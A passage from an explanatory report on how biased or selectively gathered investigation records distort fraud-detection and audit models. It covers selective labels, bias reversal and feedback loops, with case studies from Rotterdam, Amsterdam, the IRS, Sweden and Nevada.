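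The logic trees in MiDAS turned facts into findings in much the same way. Given this experiment, the staff's earlier reluctance to find fraud may have been partly the ordinary caution of people who knew they were accusing someone. Labels produced by the logic trees would not have reflected that caution.

The numbers may not apply to a benefits agency, since the participants judged meals and dogs under invented rules and had no legal training. The study also treats the majority's direct judgment as the right answer, but a caseworker who judges a claimant directly can still be wrong, particularly if the claimant's payslips never arrived.

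## What a model learns when only some cases are investigated

A model can go wrong even if every label is correct, because an agency investigates only some people and has reasons for choosing them. Anna's neighbour, who hides a lodger's rent, has no label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court doesn't learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing unless the judge releases that person. A closely related problem arises in medicine, where doctors run the definitive test on only some patients. Medical researchers have studied it as *verification bias* since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

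An analyst can leave out the people nobody checked and train only on investigated cases, or count them as clean, as the Dutch welfare experiment did. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) examines the medical version, in which untested patients are counted as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, more of its sick patients are recorded as healthy, and a model trained on the records could amplify the difference.

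Some analysts train a model to predict the human decision itself. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a British medical school that did this in the 1980s. Its program learned from earlier admission files and reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

### Three models from the same checks

Suppose an agency pays benefits to two groups, A and B, with 1,000 claimants each. In each group, 100 claims look strongly suspicious to caseworkers, and half of those are wrong. Another 200 look weakly suspicious, and 10 percent of those are wrong. The remaining 700 are all correct, so each group has 70 wrong claims.

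The caseworkers distrust group B. In group A they check only strongly suspicious claims, but in group B they also check weakly suspicious ones. We assume for now that every check reveals the truth. The database doesn't record what made a claim look suspicious, perhaps a hesitant answer on the phone, so a model can use only the claimant's group.

| What the model learns to predict | Score for A | Score for B |
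|---|---|---|
| Whether a claim is wrong, from checked claims only | 50% (50 of 100) | 23% (70 of 300) |
| Whether a claim is wrong, with unchecked claims counted as correct | 5% (50 of 1,000) | 7% (70 of 1,000) |
| Whether caseworkers check a claim | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 30% (300 of 1,000) |
| *True share of wrong claims* | *7%* | *7%* |

The model trained only on checked claims rates B, the group that the caseworkers distrusted, as lower risk. The caseworkers needed little reason to check someone in B, so they checked many honest people. They checked people in A only on strong suspicion, so a smaller share of those people were honest. Because the model has no data on the caseworkers' suspicion, it treats this difference as an effect of group membership. An agency that used these scores to choose its next cases would shift its checks towards A.

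The other two models repeat the caseworkers' bias. One is trained with every unchecked claim labeled correct, including the 20 wrong ones in A. The other is trained to predict which claims caseworkers check, so it reproduces their extra suspicion of B.

### When biased selection favours the group it targets

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved a general version of this result, which they call *bias reversal*. In their model, police officers decide which pedestrians to search for contraband. An officer knows the facts that will go into the data (X), some impressions that will not (U) and the person's race (R, which is 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people). The officer searches if

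E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τ × R

The left side is the officer's estimate of the probability that the person is carrying contraband (Y). On the right, c is the cost of a search compared with the value of finding something, and τ is the officer's bias. If c is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, the officer searches white people when the estimated risk reaches 30 percent and African Americans when it reaches 20 percent.

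Rambachan and Roth proved that as τ rises, a model trained on the results of searches gives African Americans the same scores or lower ones, and gives white people the same scores as before. The result depends on three conditions:

- The outcome is known only for people the decision-maker selects.
- The decision-maker is biased in the sense of setting a lower bar for one group, while otherwise judging risk accurately. Some random error in those judgments is allowed.
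- The decision-maker uses information that predicts the outcome but is missing from the training data.

The benefits example meets all three. If the database recorded how suspicious each claim looked, the model could learn that strong suspicion means a 50 percent risk and weak suspicion a 10 percent risk, and nothing in the data would lead it to score B lower. The result may also not hold if the bias takes another form, such as a false stereotype about how often one group breaks the rules.

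Bias reversal describes how scores change as the decision-maker becomes more biased, not whether the final scores are fair. If unbiased caseworkers had checked only strong suspicions, both groups would have scored 50 percent. The bias lowered B's score to 23 percent, still more than three times the true rate among all of B's claimants.

The researchers also proved that the model inherits the bias under the other two choices in the table. If the model predicts the search itself, or if people who weren't searched count as having no contraband, African Americans' scores rise or stay the same as τ increases. If the model has no data on race but can infer it perfectly from the other features, the results are unchanged. If it can't, the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

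Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the hidden information. They removed some searches from the data, as though these had never happened, and varied how much lower the bar for a search was for African Americans. As the bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskiest half, while the other two models placed more of them there. Because the researchers selected the searches using the rule in their own theory, the exercise demonstrates the theory but isn't evidence of how real officers choose whom to search.

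### When the investigation gives the wrong answer

The theory assumes that a search reveals the truth. Rambachan and Roth exclude cases where officers fabricate evidence against African Americans or ignore evidence against white people. The assumption is often reasonable for searches because contraband is a physical object, but a benefits check ends in a determination, which can be wrongful.

In the example, caseworkers checked 300 claims in B, of which 70 were wrong and 230 correct. Suppose they also wrongly found fault with 40 percent of the correct claims, perhaps because letters went to old addresses. That adds 92 false findings, which brings B's recorded rate to 162 out of 300, or 54 percent. If the checks in A are still accurate, A's rate remains at 50 percent, so even the model trained only on checked claims now scores B higher than A.

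About 57 percent of the findings in B would then be false. The Michigan agency reversed an even larger share of its unappealed fraud findings. The model would inherit the bias in the example once caseworkers wrongly blamed more than about 35 percent of the innocent people they checked in B. Below that rate, it would still give B the lower score.

The errors must also fall more heavily on B. If caseworkers also wrongly blamed 40 percent of the innocent people they checked in A, A's rate would rise to 70 percent and B would again look safer. But a model that counts unchecked people as clean would score B higher even if the caseworkers were equally careless with both groups. Its score for B would rise from 7 to 16 percent, compared with 7 percent for A.

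Whether a model inherits the bias therefore depends largely on whether the label is an observed fact or the agency's own judgment. An investigator's opinion of a person can influence a judgment, but it doesn't change an observed fact, such as contraband in a pocket or pay confirmed by a bank. The distrust that leads caseworkers to check B more often may also make them quicker to find fault there.

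Research on labels that depend on judgment or enforcement mostly finds that models inherit the labels' bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, models trained on biased substitutes for the true outcome will replicate the bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) examines data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, using whether police arrested the person again as the label. Using methods that rely on causal assumptions, it finds racial bias in the rearrest data and more bias in the predictions of common models trained on that data.

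Most agencies probably have both incomplete and incorrect labels. Guerdan and colleagues tested corrections for both on data from randomised trials in healthcare and employment. Models that accounted only for incorrect labels, or only for the effects of earlier decisions, still had considerable limitations.

### A test in New York's bail courts

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) examines 595,186 New York cases handled by 268 bail judges. Its outcome is pretrial misconduct, meaning that the defendant missed a court date or was arrested again. The records include this outcome only for defendants whom a judge released.

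The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The researchers could therefore measure how the misconduct rate among released defendants changed from strict judges to lenient ones, then extend the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. They estimated that 35 percent of white defendants and 44 percent of Black defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released. Among those actually released, the figures were 27 and 34 percent, so defendants with labels were on average less likely to commit misconduct than those without.

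A model trained on the released defendants recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Measuring this gap only among released defendants, the only ones whose outcomes were observed, would have understated it by 1.2 points.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull 2024), a follow-up published in a journal in 2025, tested the effect of correcting the model itself for the missing outcomes. It used a simpler model, which scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The correction reduced the average squared error by about 12.5 percent but barely changed the racial gap.

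Most of the gap came from the features. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the model treated such convictions as a sign of risk. Old enforcement records affected the scores as inputs, as Anna's cancelled debt could. Selection made the model less accurate but had little effect on the bias, so these courts showed no strong reversal. However, the measure of misconduct includes new arrests, so it may contain some police bias.

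Few agencies can make such a correction without something like random assignment. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain that standard statistical corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. These methods usually give more weight to investigated cases that resemble uninvestigated ones, which is impossible for a type of claim the agency never checks.

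When the decision-maker knew more than the data show, an analyst may be able to calculate only a range for how accurate and fair a model could be. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that selection depended on recorded facts alone and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. Caseworkers who act on a hesitant voice that the data don't record would violate the first assumption, and those who never check pensioners would violate the second.

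### How a feedback loop develops

When a model, rather than a person, chooses which cases to investigate and the agency retrains it on the results, the selection can reinforce itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes several kinds of *feedback loop*, including this one, in which the training data depend on decisions based on the model's earlier predictions.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains the mechanism with an urn model from probability theory. In a version adapted to benefits, an agency has one inspector and two districts, North and South. The urn contains balls that represent past findings, each marked with a district's name. Each day the agency draws a ball, puts it back and sends the inspector to that district. It adds another ball for the district only if the inspector finds an error.

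Suppose half the claims in each district contain errors, and the urn starts with one ball for each district. The first four visits might go as follows.

| Visit | Chance of visiting North | District visited | Result | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | North | Error | 2 North, 1 South |
| 2 | 67% | North | No error | 2 North, 1 South |
| 3 | 67% | North | Error | 3 North, 1 South |
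| 4 | 75% | South | Error | 3 North, 2 South |

North now has a 60 percent chance of the next visit, although the districts are equally honest. South has the worse record so far, with an error on its only visit compared with two errors in three visits to North. The urn doesn't reflect this because it tracks the total number of errors found, not the number per visit. This is the same mistake as in the model that counts unchecked claims as correct, and it recurs every day.

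When the true rates are equal, each district's share of visits eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and on the starting balls. If each district starts with one ball, North is as likely to end up with 5 percent of the visits as with 50 or 95 percent. If each starts with ten, North's final share will be between about 39 and 61 percent roughly two times in three.

If an urn starts with 20 balls for North and 10 for South, the inspector will, on average, go to North two-thirds of the time, no matter how many visits follow. If ten of North's balls came from wrongful determinations, later visits would not tend to correct the imbalance.

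When one district has a higher true rate, nearly all visits eventually go there, even if the rates are as close as 11 and 10 percent. But with those rates, a typical urn that starts with ten balls for each district would need about three trillion visits before 90 percent of its balls belonged to the higher-rate district. With rates of 20 and 10 percent, it would need about 5,000, which a large agency could easily make. Where the true rates are similar, the original records and early luck will matter far more in practice than the final outcome the theorem predicts.

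Ensign and colleagues also considered incidents that residents report, the equivalent of tips in a benefits system. Reports from districts the inspector has not visited weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it, because the agency still adds its own discoveries to the data.

The proposed solution is to discard a larger share of findings from the district that receives more visits. If North has two-thirds of the balls, the agency keeps each finding from North with probability one-third and each finding from South with probability two-thirds. North is visited twice as often, but each of its findings is half as likely to be kept, so the mix of balls gradually comes to reflect the true rates. An agency could achieve a similar effect by keeping every finding and giving those from North less weight.

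### Why random checks break the loop

If the agency chooses the district by tossing a coin, past findings no longer affect where the inspector goes. If the urn starts with 20 balls for North and 10 for South, and both districts have an error rate of 10 percent, the inspector will find about 150 errors in each district over 3,000 random visits. The urn will then contain roughly 170 balls for North and 160 for South, and North's share will have fallen from 67 to 52 percent.

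An agency can use a separate random sample to estimate the true rates, as the US tax service does with some of its audits, and let the model select the remaining cases. But random checks cost money and inconvenience people whom nobody suspects. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) studies a compromise in which the decision-maker sometimes overrides the model's recommendation in order to collect outcomes it would otherwise never see. For a bank, that means lending to some people who may not repay.

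Random selection cannot correct a false finding, as with the Dutch model's examples. If the inspector wrongly reports errors in South because its residents often miss letters, random visits will make the urn reflect those reports more accurately.

A model that learns from clean results as well as errors is less prone to the urn's loop, but it can keep scoring some groups too low. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a decision-maker, such as a lender, who retrains a model after learning outcomes only for people who scored above a threshold. In a benefits agency, those are the people staff check. If the model scores honest people too high, the checks can reveal this and retraining can lower their scores, which may be why the Dutch model's nationality indicator lost weight. If it scores a group too low, staff don't check its members, so the model never receives the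 examples that would correct it.

This gives false accusations some chance of being corrected, while missed violations tend to persist. The correction works only if the checks record honest people as honest. If an unanswered letter counts as an error, high scores lead to more letters and therefore to more recorded errors.

### How well the loop holds up in later tests

Most tests of the loop are simulations of policing. One of the most detailed is *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), which used crime records from Baltimore. It simulated 300 days of patrols under PredPol, a commercial prediction system, and under two versions of *hot-spot policing*, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. One version used a month of records and the other a year. An officer in a neighbourhood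 had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, and in half of the simulations residents also reported 40 percent of crimes. At the end of each day, the simulation added the day's known crimes to the data that determined the next day's patrols.

Officers became more concentrated in certain neighbourhoods over time, as the urn model predicts. This also happened under hot-spot policing, so the loop does not require a sophisticated model. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest racial gap in officers' average presence in five of them.

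The researchers concluded that PredPol still amplified bias faster, so its advantage might disappear over a longer period. But the results varied by measure. In five of the eight settings, the racial gap in officers' presence changed fastest under the hot-spot method with one month of records.

The direction of the bias was less predictable. A 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac, using drug crime in Oakland, had repeatedly sent police to poor and minority neighbourhoods. In the Baltimore simulation, the loop sometimes sent more officers to White neighbourhoods. A loop amplifies whatever differences the records contain, so results from one city may not apply to another. The Baltimore simulation also treated recorded crimes as the true ones, so it could not measure any bias already in those records.

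Semsar and colleagues review several earlier experiments that separate the effect of feedback from other causes. Chapman and colleagues spread artificial crimes evenly and at random, yet clear hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days. When they removed the feedback, no hot spots formed. The simulation always sent police to the ten highest-ranked areas, so limited police numbers may also have contributed. Akpinar and colleagues used artificial data based on Bogotá, with no feedback from police. Their models still predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely reported crimes. The bias was already in the labels, so removing a feedback loop would not have helped those districts.

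Brantingham tested the effect of false records more directly by adding crimes to real data or removing them. Adding 10 percent was enough to change the prediction model's settings noticeably, while removals had to be larger to do the same.

There is much less evidence from actual use. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, police patrolled areas chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two. But Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after using the algorithm for a long time, and that the analysts may have been in a feedback loop of their own.

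## Models trained on investigation records in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the US tax service

Agencies rarely release the records that would show how training data affected a working model. Journalists and researchers have obtained some of these records for systems in Rotterdam, Amsterdam, Sweden and the United States, and found large differences in how often the agencies selected people from different groups. It is still unknown how much wrongful determinations contributed to these differences, because nobody in these studies rechecked the old decisions.

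### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. In an average year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients. Some had to provide bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

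Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the version used in 2020 and 2021. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent a web page of charts summarising the data and accidentally left the underlying rows in the page's code. The rows contained 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' comments on appearance, but did not include the labels.

Those labels, "yes fraud" and "no fraud", came from the city's earlier investigations. "Yes fraud" covered unintentional breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. Welfare recipients must report changes in their finances or living situation, so someone who forgot to mention a new flatmate could receive the same label as someone who hid a job.

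The city picked some of the people in the training set at random and investigated others after anonymous tips. It also ran "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The model selected the rest. Because the city retrained the model every year, the results of checking the people it selected became labels for later versions, which can start a feedback loop.

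About half the people in the training set had a violation on record, compared with 21 percent of those the city had picked at random. So more than half of the non-random investigations must have recorded a violation. The labels don't show why that rate was higher. Tips and themes may have led investigators to people who had broken the rules, but investigators may also have looked harder at people they already suspected, or given them less benefit of the doubt.

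Mixing these sources can bias a model even if every finding is correct. Lighthouse Reports gives an example in which tips uncover more violations than theme investigations. If women enter the data mostly through tips, the model will associate being a woman with breaking the rules.

Young people were almost absent from the training data. Those under 27 made up about 7 percent of welfare recipients, so a representative set of this size would have contained about 880 of them, but it contained 52. Yet age was by far the most important feature, and being young raised a person's score. With so few examples, five wrong findings would have mislabeled almost a tenth of this group.

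To find out which traits mattered, the reporters made copies of the training data, changed one trait for everyone in each copy and ran the model on each one. They then compared how many people in each copy scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed it, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the reporters changed several traits together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed it as a single Dutch man.

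Some traits were linked to high scores mainly because of other characteristics that came with them. In the original data, parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child and left everything else the same, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics that parents tended to share, such as having been in a relationship.

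The model was also not very accurate. According to the city's own evaluation, it was only 50 percent better than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21 percent of cases, checks guided by the model would find them in about 32 percent. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed another of the city's test results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing".

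Without the labels, the reporters could compare scores between groups but not true rates of fraud. For example, they could show that the model scored women higher than men, but not whether women broke the rules more often or how many innocent women it flagged. They also did not know which people the city had chosen at random. The labels would have helped with these questions, but the reporters would still have needed the case files to check whether the investigators were right.

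Rotterdam wrote code to test whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it never used the code. It changed the model's feature set four times. In 2021, the city suspended the model after other internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out the new welfare applications that an investigator should examine, which employees had previously done by hand. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect and used only 15 features, none of which directly stated a person's gender or ethnic background.

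The city was unusually open about this work. It gave Lighthouse Reports its documents and code, and ran the reporters' tests on applicants' data that it could not legally share.

Smart Check was trained on past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". A positive label meant that someone had judged a closer look to be justified, not necessarily that the applicant had broken a rule. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, although the manual process flagged only about 7 percent of people.

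Before using the model on real decisions, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Its investigators then re-examined the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The results showed that the model was biased against people with a migration background. The table gives four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
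|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. On the third measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

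Every figure except the first depends on the labels. Together, the figures imply that 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants had an "investigation-worthy" label, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility that caseworkers were more likely to apply this label wrongly to non-Dutch people. If so, some of the flags the table counts as correct were mistakes too. If, for example, 5 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants had such a flag, the share wrongly flagged would be 22.7 percent instead of 17.7, and the model would be more biased than the city's test showed.

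The city tried to remove the bias by *reweighting* the training data, making some examples count for more than others. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among applications that had not needed investigating. This weakened the link between a positive label and any features correlated with nationality.

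Before reweighting, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. This gap nearly disappeared at first, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Reweighting also leaves the labels unchanged. It reduces the influence of every positive label in a group, right or wrong, so it cannot identify the people whom caseworkers had misjudged.

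From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real investigations. The bias was now reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22 percent more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but they were about as likely to be justified as under the manual process. The model had failed to meet the city's main aims, and in late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

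Most cases in the model's training data were investigation-worthy, which probably made its scores too high for ordinary applicants and led to the excess of investigations. The city could have compensated by raising the threshold for a flag. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, without the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. Chance or a different mix of applicants may also have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months.

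When employees chose whom to investigate, non-Dutch applicants seemed less likely than Dutch applicants to face an unnecessary investigation. The original model, trained on past investigations, reversed this bias instead of copying it.

The city's investigators re-examined recent applications that the model had flagged, and the city used their answers to test the model. It apparently did not review the older investigations it had used for training, since Lighthouse Reports does not describe such a review. The new answers also came from the city's own staff, who may have shared their colleagues' idea of what deserved investigation. It would have been useful to give several investigators the same old files and see how often they agreed.

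### Random audits in the US tax service

The US tax service, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has detailed results for people nobody suspected. Neither Dutch city gave the reporters such results. Most IRS audits are *operational audits* of returns that it selects using rules, staff judgment or risk scores. The IRS also conducts *research audits*, in which examiners check nearly every line of randomly selected returns. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared 780,627 operational audits of 2014 returns with 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014.

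The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They tested these estimates against North Carolina voter records, in which many people had stated their race. They then calculated the gap in audit rates with one method that tends to understate it and another that tends to overstate it. The IRS audited Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers.

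Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. An automated program selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, using rules and risk scores that do not include race. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3 percent of Black claimants and 1 percent of other claimants. A gap remained among people who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underreporting could not fully explain it.

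### How the choice of label reversed the gap

Much of the IRS's selection process is confidential, so the researchers investigated the cause of the gap by training their own models on the research audits of EITC claimants, using largely the same information that the IRS has. One model predicted how much tax a person had underreported from all sources. Another predicted only how much they had overclaimed in *refundable credits*, such as the EITC, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax.

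The researchers also ranked people by the true amounts that the research audits found. No agency could do this in practice, but it shows what a perfect prediction would achieve. The table compares the results if the IRS audited 1.45 percent of EITC claimants in each case, and it uses the lower estimate of the racial gap.

| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audited return |
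|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | not given |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The two models were trained on the same audits of the same people, and the only important difference between them was the label. One selected Black claimants more than twice as often as other claimants, while the other selected them about a quarter as often.

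The two labels identify different kinds of mistake. People who overclaim credits have often claimed a child who does not qualify. Auditors found this error on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants' returns. Family structure probably explains part of the difference, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest amounts of unpaid tax, by contrast, come from a group that is disproportionately non-Black: people with substantial business income who hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the EITC.

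Public documents describe the main EITC audit program as a search for people who do not qualify for refundable credits. The model that the researchers built for the same purpose also produced a disparity similar to the real one. They conclude that the IRS's choice of what to predict contributed substantially to the disparity.

There are practical reasons for the choice. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, which staff can usually check by post. Selecting the same number of claimants by total underreporting would raise the cost almost tenfold. The additional tax detected would far exceed the added cost, but with its current staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer people.

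This finding shows a limit of searching training data for wrongful determinations. An agency could verify that every label was true, and its model could still concentrate on one group because the agency had chosen to look for the mistakes that group makes most often.

### Prediction errors and missing fathers

The choice of label explains only part of the gap. If the IRS could rank claimants perfectly by credit overclaims, the audit rate for Black claimants would still be 1.08 percentage points higher than for other claimants. The actual gap was 1.96 points, and the researchers' model produced a gap of 1.75 points.

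Among claimants whom a perfect ranking would not have selected, the model selected 2.2 percent of Black claimants and 0.9 percent of others. The researchers also examined the measure that the IRS uses to predict whether a claimed child is ineligible, and found errors that also disadvantaged Black claimants.

One possible source of the racial gap in audit rates is the birth records that the IRS uses to check whether a child is related to the taxpayer. The father's details were missing for 54 percent of the children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37 percent of those claimed by others. A father with a valid claim may look suspicious because the record is incomplete. The gap was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than 4 percentage points.

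As Zanger-Tishler and colleagues would predict, more information did not always help. When the researchers removed six features that were unevenly distributed by race, their model performed about as well at the current audit rate and produced a much smaller gap. The IRS might not get the same result from its own model, which may use different features.

### What the tax study leaves open

The research audits solve the problem of selection, but their results are still an agency's findings. Elzayn and colleagues measured underreporting by the adjustments that auditors recommended, without accounting for appeals, so an adjustment stayed in the data even if the taxpayer later proved the auditor wrong. The auditors examined these returns very thoroughly, so their findings are probably more reliable than those of ordinary audits, but the researchers did not estimate how many were mistaken.

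Operational audits would be a riskier source of labels. The IRS conducts 94 percent of its EITC audits by post and generally refuses the item in question if the person does not reply in time. As with Anna's missing payslips, a missing reply does not necessarily mean that the claimant was ineligible, and Elzayn and colleagues point out that Black taxpayers fail to reply more often. A model trained on these outcomes could therefore score Black claimants too high. The IRS has not made public how far its own risk scores rely on such outcomes.

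The study is therefore strong evidence that selection and the choice of label can produce a large racial gap, but it does not isolate the effect of wrongful determinations. To do that, researchers would need to decide a sample of ordinary audits again and compare a model trained on the original findings with one trained on the corrected findings.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which applications to investigate for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet did not have the model, but they obtained the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random.

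In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistake, it flagged women more than 1.7 times as often as men, and people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as those with a Swedish background. The random sample allowed the reporters to make this comparison, which had been impossible in Rotterdam. But they could not explain the differences, because the agency refused to disclose the model's features or say whether the model was trained on random cases.

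The outcomes recorded mistakes in applications, whether or not the parent had cheated. For its public fraud estimates, however, the agency took a random sample of applications and treated mistakes as intentional if they involved two or more wrongly paid days, although caseworkers had not investigated intent. This rule classed almost a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud, while a four-day rule would have classed just over 6 percent that way. There is no evidence that the agency trained its model on this category, but a model trained on it would predict the length of a mistake rather than intent.

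### Language models that draft rulings from old cases

A newer kind of system can reuse past decisions without training on them. Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation has worked with Google on a tool that drafts rulings on appeals over unemployment benefits. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the tool compares the hearing transcript with state and federal law and relevant earlier cases, then recommends a decision. The referee who held the hearing checks the draft and issues the final ruling.

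Nevada's DETR chose *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to an existing language model along with the question. DETR said in 2024 that it would not train a new model for this purpose, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The database contains unemployment law and previous appeals cases, so an old ruling, like Anna's cancelled debt, is an input to the new decision and not a training label.

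A single wrong ruling can do more harm here than a false label in a training set, because the search retrieves the cases most similar to the new one. Suppose a referee wrongly denies benefits to a hotel worker who resigned after her employer cut her hours, and a court later overturns the ruling. If the database contains the ruling but not the court's decision, the search may return it whenever another hotel worker appeals after resigning over cut hours. The tool could then recommend the same mistake and cite a real case in support.

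Officials' accounts of how well the tool works are hard to reconcile. CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* reported in June 2025 that it was in use and 99.99 percent accurate. Nevada DETR's award application, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), describes decision times up to 75 percent shorter. But The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that poor accuracy had delayed the tool, which the agency planned to introduce in the coming weeks. In tests, it had sometimes cited the wrong state law or failed to use all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems. The earlier figures may have come from trials, though the officials did not present them that way.

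The contract with Google requires the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, in 90 percent of cases, and DETR has tested the tool on old appeals. Such a test could reveal errors in the old rulings as well as the tool's own if the workers study the evidence and decide each case themselves. If they instead treat the original ruling as the right answer, any mistake the tool repeats from it will count as correct, as in a held-out test on an agency's own labels. DETR has not explained which method it used.

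The agency's public statements in 2025 and 2026 also do not make clear how it treats overturned decisions. The award application describes recommendations "grounded in relevant statutes and precedents", but does not explain how the agency chose those precedents or whether it removed rulings that a court had reversed. Officials did not address the question in their interviews with Route Fifty or The Nevada Independent. DETR may have a filter that it has not described, or the database may treat an overturned ruling like any other.

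New rulings could add to the problem. Nevada DETR describes a "virtuous cycle" in which referees' decisions and feedback refine the tool. If finished rulings enter the database, a mistake that a referee misses could support the next draft. Referees can prevent this by revising drafts they disagree with, and the agency investigates the discrepancies. How often they notice mistakes will depend partly on how much time they take. In 2025 the agency's chief information officer expected a review to take three to five minutes, but the 2026 estimate was 10 to 30 minutes.

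Removing overturned rulings would be sensible, but it would leave many wrong ones in place. Some people who lose an appeal will not go to court. Those who do may be unable to correct a factual mistake, because a Nevada district court cannot replace the referee's judgment of the facts with its own, as Elizabeth Carmona of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo. For instance, a ruling that wrongly found that someone had resigned could survive a court challenge and remain in the database as a valid precedent.

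## How to trace labels and measure how many are wrong

If an agency leaves overturned findings out of its training set, it removes only the errors that somebody challenged. To find the others, it needs to know how staff or software reached each finding and to check a sample of findings properly. Software that searches for wrong labels can help decide which cases to check first, but it tends to miss errors that a faulty rule produced.

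### A provenance record for each finding

An agency should record label provenance when it makes a determination, because much of the information is hard to reconstruct later. The table shows what a record of Anna's housing benefit case could contain.

| Field | Anna's record |
|---|---|
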